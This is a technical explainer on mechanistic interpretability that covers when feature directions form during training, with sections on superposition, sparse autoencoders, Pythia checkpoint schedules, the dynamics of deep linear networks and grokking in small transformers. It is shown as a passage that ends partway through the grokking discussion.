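# When features become separable directions during neural network training

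## What a separable feature direction is, and how training is observed

A feature direction is a direction in a neural network's internal space that corresponds to one property of the network's input. For example, when a language model processes the word "keys", it computes a long list of numbers, and in many models a single weighted sum of those numbers is enough to tell plural nouns from singular ones. These directions form during training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to improve the network's predictions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, investigate when the directions form, whether they form suddenly or gradually, and whether they stay fixed afterwards. Studies differ in what they count as the formation of a feature, so their answers depend a good deal on the definition used.

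### Activations and the residual stream

A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input. They form a vector, and the space that vector lies in is called activation space. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token alone. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs. After the last layer, the readout, or unembedding matrix, turns the stream into a score for each possible next token. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have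 tens of thousands in large ones.

The individual coordinates of the stream have no special meaning. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave the same way. Researchers therefore look for directions rather than single coordinates. This also complicates any claim that a direction has moved, because if the whole space rotated slowly during training, every feature would change direction while the model kept computing the same thing.

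### Features as directions

A feature, in the usual loose sense, is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "plural noun". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, discuss several stricter definitions and commit themselves to none. Their picture of how a network stores features is more definite. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$, and when several features are present with strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$ the activation is

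$$x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Only this last step is linear. The strengths can be complicated functions of the text. For example, recognising "sheep" as plural in "two sheep" requires context.

The claim that networks work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states it as $f(x) = Az(x)$, where $x$ is the input text, $f(x)$ is the activation, $A$ is a matrix with one column per feature, and $z(x)$ is a list of non-negative strengths, at most $K$ of which are nonzero. The paper also proves that if the features occur in a rich enough variety of combinations, any rival dictionary that is efficient in both its size and the number of features it needs per input either coincides with $A$ or needs at least twice as many features for at least one input. This gives some reassurance that a feature can have a definite direction, provided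 that the network has a sparse description.

It is not settled whether neural networks represent concepts as directions, as the linear representation hypothesis claims. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have linear representations, from a strong version, that all do. The evidence it lists supports the weak version: linear classifiers succeed, adding a direction to the activations steers the model, and dictionary learning finds units that people can interpret. An early form of the hypothesis also claimed that every feature is one-dimensional, which later work refuted.

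Linear separability is a weaker condition than having a feature direction. A property is linearly separable when a flat boundary in activation space divides the inputs that have it from those that don't. This means some vector $w$ and threshold $b$ give $w \cdot x > b$ for every activation vector $x$ in the first group and $w \cdot x < b$ for every one in the second. Plurality might be linearly separable in a network with no single "plural" direction, because a dozen narrower directions (plural animals, plural tools and so on) happen to lie on the same side of the boundary.

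### A two-dimensional example, and superposition

Suppose activation space had only two dimensions, with "plural noun" along $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and "animal" along $d_2 = (0.2, 0.98)$. Both vectors have length 1 (to rounding). Their dot product is 0.2, so the angle between them is about 78 degrees rather than 90. Three words then look like this:

| Word | Plural strength | Animal strength | Activation | Projection on $d_1$ |
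|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 3 | 0 | (3, 0) | 3.0 |
| cats | 3 | 2 | (3.4, 1.96) | 3.4 |
| cat | 0 | 2 | (0.4, 1.96) | 0.4 |

The word "cat" is singular, but it scores 0.4 on the plural direction because the animal and plural directions overlap. This effect is called interference. It does little harm here because a boundary at 1 still separates "keys" and "cats" from "cat", and would do so until the animal feature reached a strength of 5.

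The vector $w = (1, -0.204)$ detects the plural feature better than $d_1$ does. Projecting on $w$ without normalizing it gives 3, 3 and 0 for the three words, which are exactly the plural strengths, yet $w$ is about 11.5 degrees from $d_1$. So the best vector for detecting a feature need not be the one along which the feature adds to the activation, and a classifier's weights are a different object from a feature direction even when both concern plural nouns.

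A network could avoid the overlap between two features in two dimensions, but a plane has no room for three perpendicular directions, so with a third feature no choice of $w$ would recover all three strengths exactly in every combination. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap. Elhage and Hume's team trained toy networks to squeeze five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, networks of this kind stored more of them and accepted the overlap. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and a nonlinear step can remove the remaining interference. In the example, subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero leaves 2 for "keys" and nothing for "cat".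 Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more directions that are almost perpendicular.

### The sparse autoencoder

Given only a pile of activations, how would anyone recover $d_1$ and $d_2$? The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second model that rebuilds each activation from a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give its basic form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

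$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest strengths, so it needs no penalty on their sum.

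Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector of unit $i$, which the dictionary adds to the reconstruction when that unit is active with strength 1. It is the SAE's estimate of $d_i$, and in SAE studies "feature direction" means this vector. The matching row of the encoder detects the feature, like $w$ in the example above.

The toy example shows why the penalty tends to find the right directions. Suppose every dictionary vector has length 1. If the entries are $d_1$ and $d_2$, reconstructing "cat" takes a total strength of 2. With the plain axes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, an equally perfect reconstruction takes $0.4 + 1.96 = 2.36$. But the penalty can also favor merging features. If plural nouns and animals nearly always occurred together in the proportions of "cats", a single unit pointing along $(3.4, 1.96)$ could represent both with a strength of 3.92 instead of 5, and the dictionary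 would merge the two features. What an SAE isolates therefore depends on the data as well as the network.

SAEs also miss some of the information in a network's activations. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million units on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute GPT-4 used. Failing to find a unit for plural nouns at some point in training is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the feature at that point.

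### Four events that studies date

To follow a feature through training, researchers repeat a measurement on successive saved copies of the model. Four measurements are common, and each shows when a different event happens. The step numbers below are invented to show how these events could happen at different times for a plural-noun feature in a single run of 143,000 steps.

- The property becomes decodable. At step 512 a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that researchers fit to the activations, recognises plural nouns that it never saw while they fitted it.
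- The model uses it. At step 2,000, deleting the plural direction from the activations makes the model continue "the keys" with "is" instead of "are". At step 1,000 the same deletion changed nothing.
- A dictionary isolates it. At step 6,000 an SAE has one unit that is active on plural nouns and on little else. In earlier SAEs several units shared the work, each covering some of the nouns.
- Its direction settles. From step 90,000 onwards the decoder vector stays within a few degrees of its final position.

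None of these implies the next. A probe can combine many directions into one boundary, so it may succeed well before any single unit matches the property. Later layers may ignore information that a probe picks up easily, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers should be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. A unit can also respond to the same words at two checkpoints even though its vector has changed direction between them. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that directions kept drifting after the features were recognisable, and stabilised fully only late in training.

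The training step at which a feature counts as isolated also depends on a threshold. Gao and colleagues, for instance, score how well the single best unit predicts each of 61 labelled properties, and someone has to decide what score counts as isolated. If the score rises slowly during training, a stricter threshold can move that step by thousands.

### What checkpoints allow

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one training step. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can feed the same sentences to each one and fit a new probe or dictionary each time. If the developer has also published the training data in order, researchers can look up what the model had seen by each checkpoint. They can also resume training from a checkpoint with altered data. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training,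 replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining data to see how the model's gender bias changed.

*EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained to completion on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run, and the checkpoints consistently performed worse. A checkpoint at step 10,000 of a longer run therefore can't be treated as a model whose full training lasted 10,000 steps, though this matters less for questions about timing within one run.

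The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. It usually rises from zero during an initial warmup and then declines. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) followed the later training of one open model and found that its semantic structures were dissimilar while the rate was high and converged as it fell to zero. Directions may therefore stop moving late in training partly because the updates have become small.

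### The Pythia schedule

Much of the work on feature timing uses Pythia, a suite of language models that the non-profit group EleutherAI released in 2023. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with residual streams 512 to 5,120 dimensions wide. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public text collection, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. All models trained on the same version saw the same data in the same order.

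Every model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at ten steps doubling from 1 to 512, and every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Multiplying a checkpoint's step number by about 2.1 million therefore gives the number of tokens processed, and dividing it by 143,000 gives the share of training completed. The configuration table in *Pythia* (2023) lists warmup as 1% of the run, which is 1,430 steps.

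| Step | Tokens seen | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | 0.0007% |
| 64 | 134 million | 0.04% |
| 512 (last of the early checkpoints) | 1.07 billion | 0.36% |
| 1,000 (next checkpoint) | 2.10 billion | 0.70% |
| 1,430 (end of warmup, no checkpoint) | 3.00 billion | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 7.0% |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

EleutherAI saved no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. The model trains on about a billion tokens in that gap, nearly half of its total by step 1,000, while the learning rate is still rising. A feature that forms at step 600 and one that forms at step 950 get the same date because both first appear in the step 1,000 checkpoint.

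Many plots of training use a logarithmic axis for training steps, which affects how sudden a change looks. The midpoint of a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 143,000 is step 378, or 0.26% of the way through training. A rise from step 100 to step 10,000 looks gradual on this axis, where it takes up nearly two fifths of the length, but looks like a jump on a linear axis, where it falls within the first 7%.

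Few studies use all 154 Pythia checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 32, of which 20 fall before step 10,000. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses all the early checkpoints but skips from step 3,000 to step 13,000, so its data cannot show when a change occurred within those 21 billion tokens. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples roughly every 20 billion tokens, an interval several times longer than Pythia's warmup. The original suite also has only one run per size and dataset. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs, bringing the total to ten random seeds at each of five sizes, so researchers can now check whether the timing of a change is specific to one run.

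### Other models with public checkpoints

As of 2026, Pythia is one of several model families with public training checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes checkpoints for its OLMo models, including OLMo 2 at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and OLMo 3 at 7 billion. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* reports 267 checkpoints for the OLMo model it studied, saved at least every 1,000 steps. The LLM360 project has released checkpoints for Amber and Crystal, both with 7 billion parameters, and Stanford's CRFM has done so for its versions of GPT-2. For post-training, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses checkpoints from every stage of Ai2's Tülu 3.1.

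BLOOM and SmolLM3 also have public checkpoints, but the files need checking. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that 10 of BLOOM's 40 checkpoints were byte-for-byte duplicates under different step numbers, and dropped both members of each pair because nobody could tell which step number was right. Step numbers also aren't comparable across model families, because batch sizes differ, so it is safer to measure training in tokens. Even within Pythia, the same step number can mean different amounts of training, because a preliminary version, which EleutherAI replaced in March 2023, used batches twice as large for three of the model sizes.

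OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish training checkpoints for their leading closed models, so outside researchers can query the finished models but cannot find the step at which a feature appeared. The checkpoint studies named here all use open models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. Only those companies could directly check whether the timings hold for much larger models.

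## What theory and toy models predict about timing

No one has derived when a given feature will form in a large language model. Much smaller networks are easier to analyse because some have exact solutions, and in others researchers choose the features and can plot every feature direction at every training step. Studies of these networks explain how smooth changes in the weights can produce features suddenly. They also predict which features form first, though under assumptions that language models violate.

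### A growth law for deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of two weight matrices, one into a hidden layer and one out of it. They assumed gradient descent on the squared error, a small learning rate, small initial weights, and whitened inputs, whose components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

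Under these assumptions the data affect learning only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into modes, which are the nearest thing to features in this setting. Each mode links a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value $s$ measures how strong the link is. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives an example in which the inputs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the outputs are properties such as being able to move or having petals. One mode separates the animals from the plants, and weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

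Saxe and colleagues then chose starting weights for which the modes do not interact, so that they could solve each one separately. Let $a$ be the product of a mode's weight into the hidden layer and its weight out again, with the two weights equal. This product is how strongly the network has learned the mode, and it obeys

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/a_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

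where $a_0$ is the starting value and $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. With $\tau = 1$ and $a_0 = 0.001$, a strong mode and a weak one reach each level at these times:

| Mode strength $s$ | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned | Length of the 10–90% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 2.20 |

When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one is still below 1% of its final strength. Between times 1.31 and 2.35 neither changes much, so the loss curve has a flat stretch between two drops.

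The plateau comes from the factor $a$ in the growth equation. The gradient on the weight into the hidden layer is proportional to the weight out of it, and vice versa, so when both are close to zero neither changes much. For $s = 1$, the mode grows at a rate of 0.002 at the start and 0.5 at half strength, which is 250 times faster. The growth is exponential from the start, with no change in the dynamics when the visible rise begins, and it slows only when little error remains. Stronger modes are learned first because the exponential rate, $2s/\tau$, increases with $s$.

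A network with a single weight matrix has no such factor and no plateau. Both modes in the table would reach half strength at about time 0.69. The staging therefore comes from depth, and the size of the initial weights controls how sharp it looks. Reducing $a_0$ to $10^{-6}$ moves the two half-strength times to 1.90 and 6.91 but doesn't change how long each rise takes. The strong mode's rise takes a quarter as long as the weak mode's, but the two look almost equally wide on a logarithmic time axis.

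Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 inputs, each paired with 1,000 output properties generated from a five-level tree. It was a reasonable approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights, even though such weights do not satisfy the special starting conditions. It was also close for a network with tanh neurons, though they cautioned that this probably depends on the task.

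### What the growth law dates

The quantity $a$ describes the whole path from input to output, so in this theory a feature cannot form without also affecting the output. However, the hidden layer separates items before the output changes much. Saxe and colleagues showed that the separation between items along a mode's hidden direction grows as $\sqrt{a}$, so when the network has learned 1% of a mode, the hidden layer already has 10% of the final separation. The weak mode in the table reaches this point at time 1.16, about a third of the time it takes to reach half strength. A sensitive enough classifier would therefore detect the feature much earlier than it appears in the loss curve.

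A feature can be *decodable* even earlier. At initialization the hidden layer is a random projection of the input, and if it has at least as many neurons as there are items, a flat boundary can almost certainly separate any grouping of the items, meaningful or not. Training adds a preference for groupings that matter to the task. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found that in very wide networks a single gradient step already adds such a preference to the pattern of similarities between hidden vectors. The added term grows with the square of the learning rate, and in layer $\ell$ it is proportional to $\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)/6$, which gives 1, 5 and 14 for the first three layers. So learning is already under way during the plateau, and its effect is larger in deeper layers.

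Separation does not always improve steadily. Broad distinctions usually have larger singular values than fine ones, so the network learns "animal" before "bird" or "fish". In the salmon example, the network's estimate that a salmon can fly rises at first, because the salmon shares modes with the canary, and then falls once the network learns the mode that distinguishes them. Saxe and colleagues proved that a network with one weight matrix never makes this kind of temporary error.

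The growth law does not describe drift, because with the special starting weights each mode keeps its initial hidden direction and only its strength changes.

Even the rule that stronger structure is learned first has exceptions. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applied this style of analysis to a simplified language model and found that reweighting the squared loss made the network learn all the modes at once. Overlap between features also affects how fast they are learned. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) analysed a network that stores features in superposition while learning to imitate a linear function. If the overlapping features reinforce one another, learning speeds up. If their directions are random, the overlap mixes their learning signals, and the features are learned at more similar speeds. The paper's experiments fell between these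 extremes. Since language models probably store many features in superposition, the gaps in timing between strong and weak features may be smaller than the growth law implies.

### Neurons that align before they grow

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, extended the picture of plateaus and drops to two-layer networks with nonlinear neurons. They call a neuron dormant while its weights are close to zero and active once it noticeably affects the output. A dormant neuron's utility is the average product of its output and the error left by the active neurons. Gradient descent turns the neuron's weight vector towards higher utility and lengthens it. Near zero, the turning is much faster than the lengthening, because the rate of lengthening has an extra factor of the vector's tiny length. The neuron's direction therefore settles during the plateau, and the loss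 drops only when the neuron becomes large. All the active neurons then adjust together, which changes the remaining error and therefore the utilities of the neurons that are still dormant.

A neuron activates when its utility, added up over time, reaches a threshold:

$$\int_0^{t} \kappa\, U\, dt' = \frac{c}{\eta}, \qquad c = \begin{cases} -\ln \|\theta_0\| & \kappa = 2 \\ \dfrac{\|\theta_0\|^{2-\kappa} - 1}{\kappa - 2} & \kappa > 2 \end{cases}$$

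Here $U$ is the utility, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\|\theta_0\|$ the neuron's initial length. Near zero, the utility is proportional to the weights raised to the power $\kappa$, which is typically 2 for a linear neuron and 3 for one that squares its input. With an initial length of 0.001, $c$ is 6.9 for the linear neuron and 999 for the squaring neuron. So the kind of nonlinearity can change the wait by a factor of more than a hundred, even when the data contain equally useful structure.

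The researchers used this method to explain how networks with squaring neurons learn modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number). These networks acquire Fourier features (waves of particular frequencies) in decreasing order of coefficient size. Modular addition is also a standard task for studying grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) describes a first stage of grokking called "lazy learning", in which the output layer learns to use hidden features that have not yet changed.

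In Kunin's networks a direction settles before the feature affects the output, while Xu and colleagues saw feature directions in language models drift long after the features were recognisable. These findings don't strictly conflict, because a neuron's weights are a different object from an SAE's decoder vector, and active neurons keep adjusting. But language models may not follow the same order as small networks. Kunin and colleagues proved that their approximation becomes exact as the initial weights shrink to zero, but only for diagonal linear networks, an especially simple kind. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists as an open problem whether training follows this staircase all the way through, especially in deeper networks.

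### Jumps between arrangements in superposition

The modes of a deep linear network are orthogonal, so they don't compete for dimensions, but features do in the toy model that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. Each input is a list of $n$ feature values, each of which is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and the model is trained to reconstruct it as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. Column $W_i$ is by construction the direction of feature $i$, so finding it doesn't require a probe or a dictionary.

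Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The left-hand sum falls when the model represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises when their directions overlap. For a linear model the overlap always costs too much, so it stores at most $m$ features. The ReLU removes negative interference at no cost when only one feature is active, so sparse features can share dimensions, preferably by pointing in opposite directions.

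To measure the sharing, Elhage's team gave each feature a dimensionality. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the directions of features $i$ and $j$, the dimensionality of feature $i$ is

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j \|W_j\|^2 \cos^2 \theta_{ij}}$$

The sum includes feature $i$ itself, for which the cosine is 1. For vectors of length 1 the formula works out as follows:

- A lone feature, at right angles to all the others, has $D = 1/1 = 1$.
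- In an opposed pair the cosine between the two is $-1$, so each feature has $D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2$.
- With three features at 120 degrees the cosines between them are $-1/2$, so each has $D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3$.

The three features at 120 degrees have a total dimensionality of 2, the number of dimensions they occupy. Rotating the whole space doesn't change $D$, which removes one difficulty in comparing directions across checkpoints.

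In trained models, dimensionalities clustered at a few such fractions. In one model whose features all ended up in opposed pairs, some features' dimensionalities jumped abruptly between values during training, and some features swapped places. The loss barely dropped at the first jump and dropped more at the second. In another run, with six features in three dimensions, the features went through several distinct arrangements before ending as an octahedron, and each stage was visible in the loss curve.

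A feature's dimensionality can jump without its direction changing. If a new feature appears opposite a lone one, the lone feature's dimensionality falls from 1 to 1/2 even though its vector has not moved. These runs are a few striking examples from a short part of a paper about fully trained models, and Elhage's team thought the neat geometry might be partly peculiar to the toy model. But they suspected that smooth loss curves in larger models consist of many small jumps of this kind.

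### Plateaus as polygons

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) identified the plateaus for six features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature active at a time. They proved that regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient is zero and training slows down. In a pentagon, for example, five features have evenly spaced directions and the model does not represent the sixth. Training runs paused at losses that matched those of polygons and their variants, and one route led from a square to a pentagon. The team started many runs near a square to make transitions easy to see, so the runs don't show how often ordinary training takes this route.

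Each drop in loss came with a rise in the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, which measures a solution's complexity. In simple cases, $\lambda$ is half the number of independent weight changes that increase the loss. It is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, because representing the sixth feature constrains two more coordinates and a bias. The hexagon's loss is lower, at 0.048 compared with 0.069.

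The team compared gradient descent with Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. A Bayesian learner has no training steps, so its progress is measured by the number of examples, $n$. It favours the region of weights with the lowest value of roughly $nL + \lambda \ln n$, plus a constant, where $L$ is the loss. The complexity term $\lambda \ln n$ can outweigh the difference in loss when $n$ is small, but the loss dominates as $n$ grows. The theory predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and sampling from the Bayesian distribution showed it between 600 and 700.

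Gradient descent did not make that switch in their experiments. A network can therefore keep an arrangement with no direction for the sixth feature even when the data support a better one. Chen and colleagues proposed that every transition during training has a Bayesian counterpart, but this example shows that not every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training. Even if their proposal is right, we can't infer a training step from a threshold in the number of examples.

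Later toy-model studies use larger models but mostly describe the end of training. In models with 1,000 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that more frequent features tended to have longer vectors, and that most vectors had lengths near 0 or 1. Either sudden or gradual growth during training could produce this pattern.

### Why concepts become linear at all

The models so far assume linear directions. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, asked why next-token prediction would produce them. They assumed that text reflects a set of binary concepts, such as royal or not, and male or female. Each next token corresponds to a value for every concept, while a context fixes only some of them. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so both "king" and "queen" can follow. The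 model assigns a vector $f(d)$ to each context $d$ and a vector $g(y)$ to each token $y$, and a softmax turns their dot products into probabilities. Gender counts as linear if changing it alone always moves the token vector in the same direction, so that $g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})$ is parallel to $g(\text{man}) - g(\text{woman})$.

Their initial argument uses the ratio between two probabilities:

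$$\ln \frac{p(\text{king} \mid d)}{p(\text{queen} \mid d)} = f(d) \cdot \big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big)$$

Suppose gender is independent of the other concepts and the model has learned the right probabilities. Then in any context that leaves gender open, the ratio of the probabilities of "king" and "queen" equals the ratio for "man" and "woman". The vector differences "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" therefore have the same dot product with every such context vector, so they must agree within the space those context vectors span. But real concepts are rarely independent, and the argument doesn't constrain the differences outside that space.

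Jiang's team also analyzed gradient descent. If a context fixes gender as male, the probability of "queen" should be zero, and a softmax output can approach zero only as differences between dot products grow ever larger. With the context vectors held fixed, learning $g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})$ amounts to separating a "male" context from a "female" one under an exponential loss. Gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the contexts, so $g(\text{man}) - g(\text{woman})$ converges to the same one. The team also proved that if the context and token vectors are trained together, starting at right angles and with equal lengths, the difference between the two context vectors ends up in the same direction.

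These theorems describe the limit of infinite training, and a finite run may still be far from it. In a small example, the male context is at $(1, 0)$, the female context is at $(-1, 0)$, and the token difference starts at $(0, 1)$. Following the gradient leaves its second coordinate at 1 and increases the first as $\ln(1 + 2t)$. The token difference is 18 degrees from its final direction at time 10, 7.5 degrees at time 1,000 and 3.9 degrees at time 1,000,000. The concept separates the contexts almost at once, but its direction keeps changing slowly for the rest of training.

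In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between vector differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, and it rose quickly as the loss fell. In LLaMA-2, differences between contexts aligned better with the token differences for matching concepts than with those for other concepts, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues gave every context its own freely adjustable vector, so their theory has no transformer layers and cannot predict where in the network a direction forms.

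Theory about how linearity develops during training is recent. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives, for two concepts, how the cosine similarity between a concept's directions changes during training and how it differs between layers. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that true and false statements abruptly became linearly separable in a small language model after about 7,500 batches, or a million examples. This was relatively long after the model had perfectly memorised its training facts. In a deep linear network, the loss falls as a mode's strength rises, so the growth law for these networks gives no reason to expect such a delay.

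### What the models leave out

The growth law's most obvious omission is nonlinearity. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach towards ReLU networks by building them out of linear modules, and Kunin's method handles two-layer networks of nonlinear neurons. A transformer also has attention and dozens of layers, and none of these results predicts when a feature forms in one.

The toy models also depend on knowing the true features. Calculating a feature's dimensionality requires the direction of every feature that shares its space, but researchers studying a language model have only a dictionary's estimates of those directions. If the dictionary misses a neighbouring feature, the estimated dimensionality is too high.

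Most of this theory assumes a constant learning rate. The growth law can easily include a schedule, because changing the rate only stretches or compresses time. With Pythia's warmup of 1,430 steps, and assuming that the rate rises linearly, the first 512 steps equal about 92 steps at the full rate, and the first 1,000 equal about 350. Warmup would therefore delay the earliest features and make them seem to arrive more suddenly. But language models normally train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients. Small gradients need not mean small steps under Adam, so the plateaus could be much shorter than the growth law implies. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses a learning-rate schedule, with as many as 10,000 features, but measures the features only after training.

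A language model may have millions of features, so its loss curve may not show how suddenly each one forms. Under the growth law with $a_0 = 0.001$, modes that differ in strength by less than a factor of about two are partway through their rise at the same time. If the strengths cover a continuous range, some modes are always rising, and the total loss falls smoothly however sharply each mode rises. When the loss curve is smooth, only measurements of individual features can show whether they form suddenly or gradually.

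## Small transformers trained from scratch: sudden behaviour and gradual formation

In a small enough transformer, researchers can work out how a mechanism operates and then measure its parts throughout training. The best-known studies date from 2022 to 2024. In several, the model's behaviour changed suddenly, although the parts behind it had been growing for some time. Later work has mostly revised the explanation of the timing. Many of these studies track attention patterns or whole circuits rather than feature directions, so the times they report don't all refer to the same event.

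### The circuit behind grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 50 + 80 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with one weight update per pass through the training data (an epoch), and tested it on the rest. The network showed a delay called grokking. It soon answered the training pairs perfectly, but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

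The finished network adds by rotating around circles. Its embedding represents each number $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, for a few frequencies $k$. The attention and neuron layers then add the two angles, $\theta = w_k a$ and $\phi = w_k b$, using the identity

$$\cos(\theta + \phi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\phi - \sin\theta\,\sin\phi$$

and the matching one for sines. The readout gives each candidate answer $c$ a score close to

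$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive weights. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, so the waves add up there and partly cancel elsewhere. The network in the main experiment used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 50 + 80, frequency 14 alone would give the right answer, 17, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 25 a score of 0.998. With all five frequencies equally weighted, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores only about 1.4.

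For each key frequency of these waves, Nanda and colleagues found two feature directions in the space of neuron activations, one for the cosine of the sum and one for the sine. Keeping only those ten directions halved the test loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing uniformly.

### Why test accuracy jumped

To follow the circuit through training, the team measured the loss after altering the network's output scores in two ways. Restricted loss uses only a constant and the waves at the key frequencies, so it falls as the Fourier circuit improves. Excluded loss, which the team measured on the training pairs, leaves out only the key frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing the five key ones should affect them little. A rising excluded loss therefore means the network increasingly depends on the Fourier circuit, even for pairs it had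 memorised.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

So the features affected the network's answers to training pairs for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. On unseen pairs, the memorised solution still added large, irrelevant scores. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes these as noise that interferes with the general algorithm until that algorithm becomes competitive. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 4 points, while memorisation adds 6 points to a wrong one. The network would still choose the wrong answer if the lead grew to 5, but it would choose the right one if memorisation added only 3.

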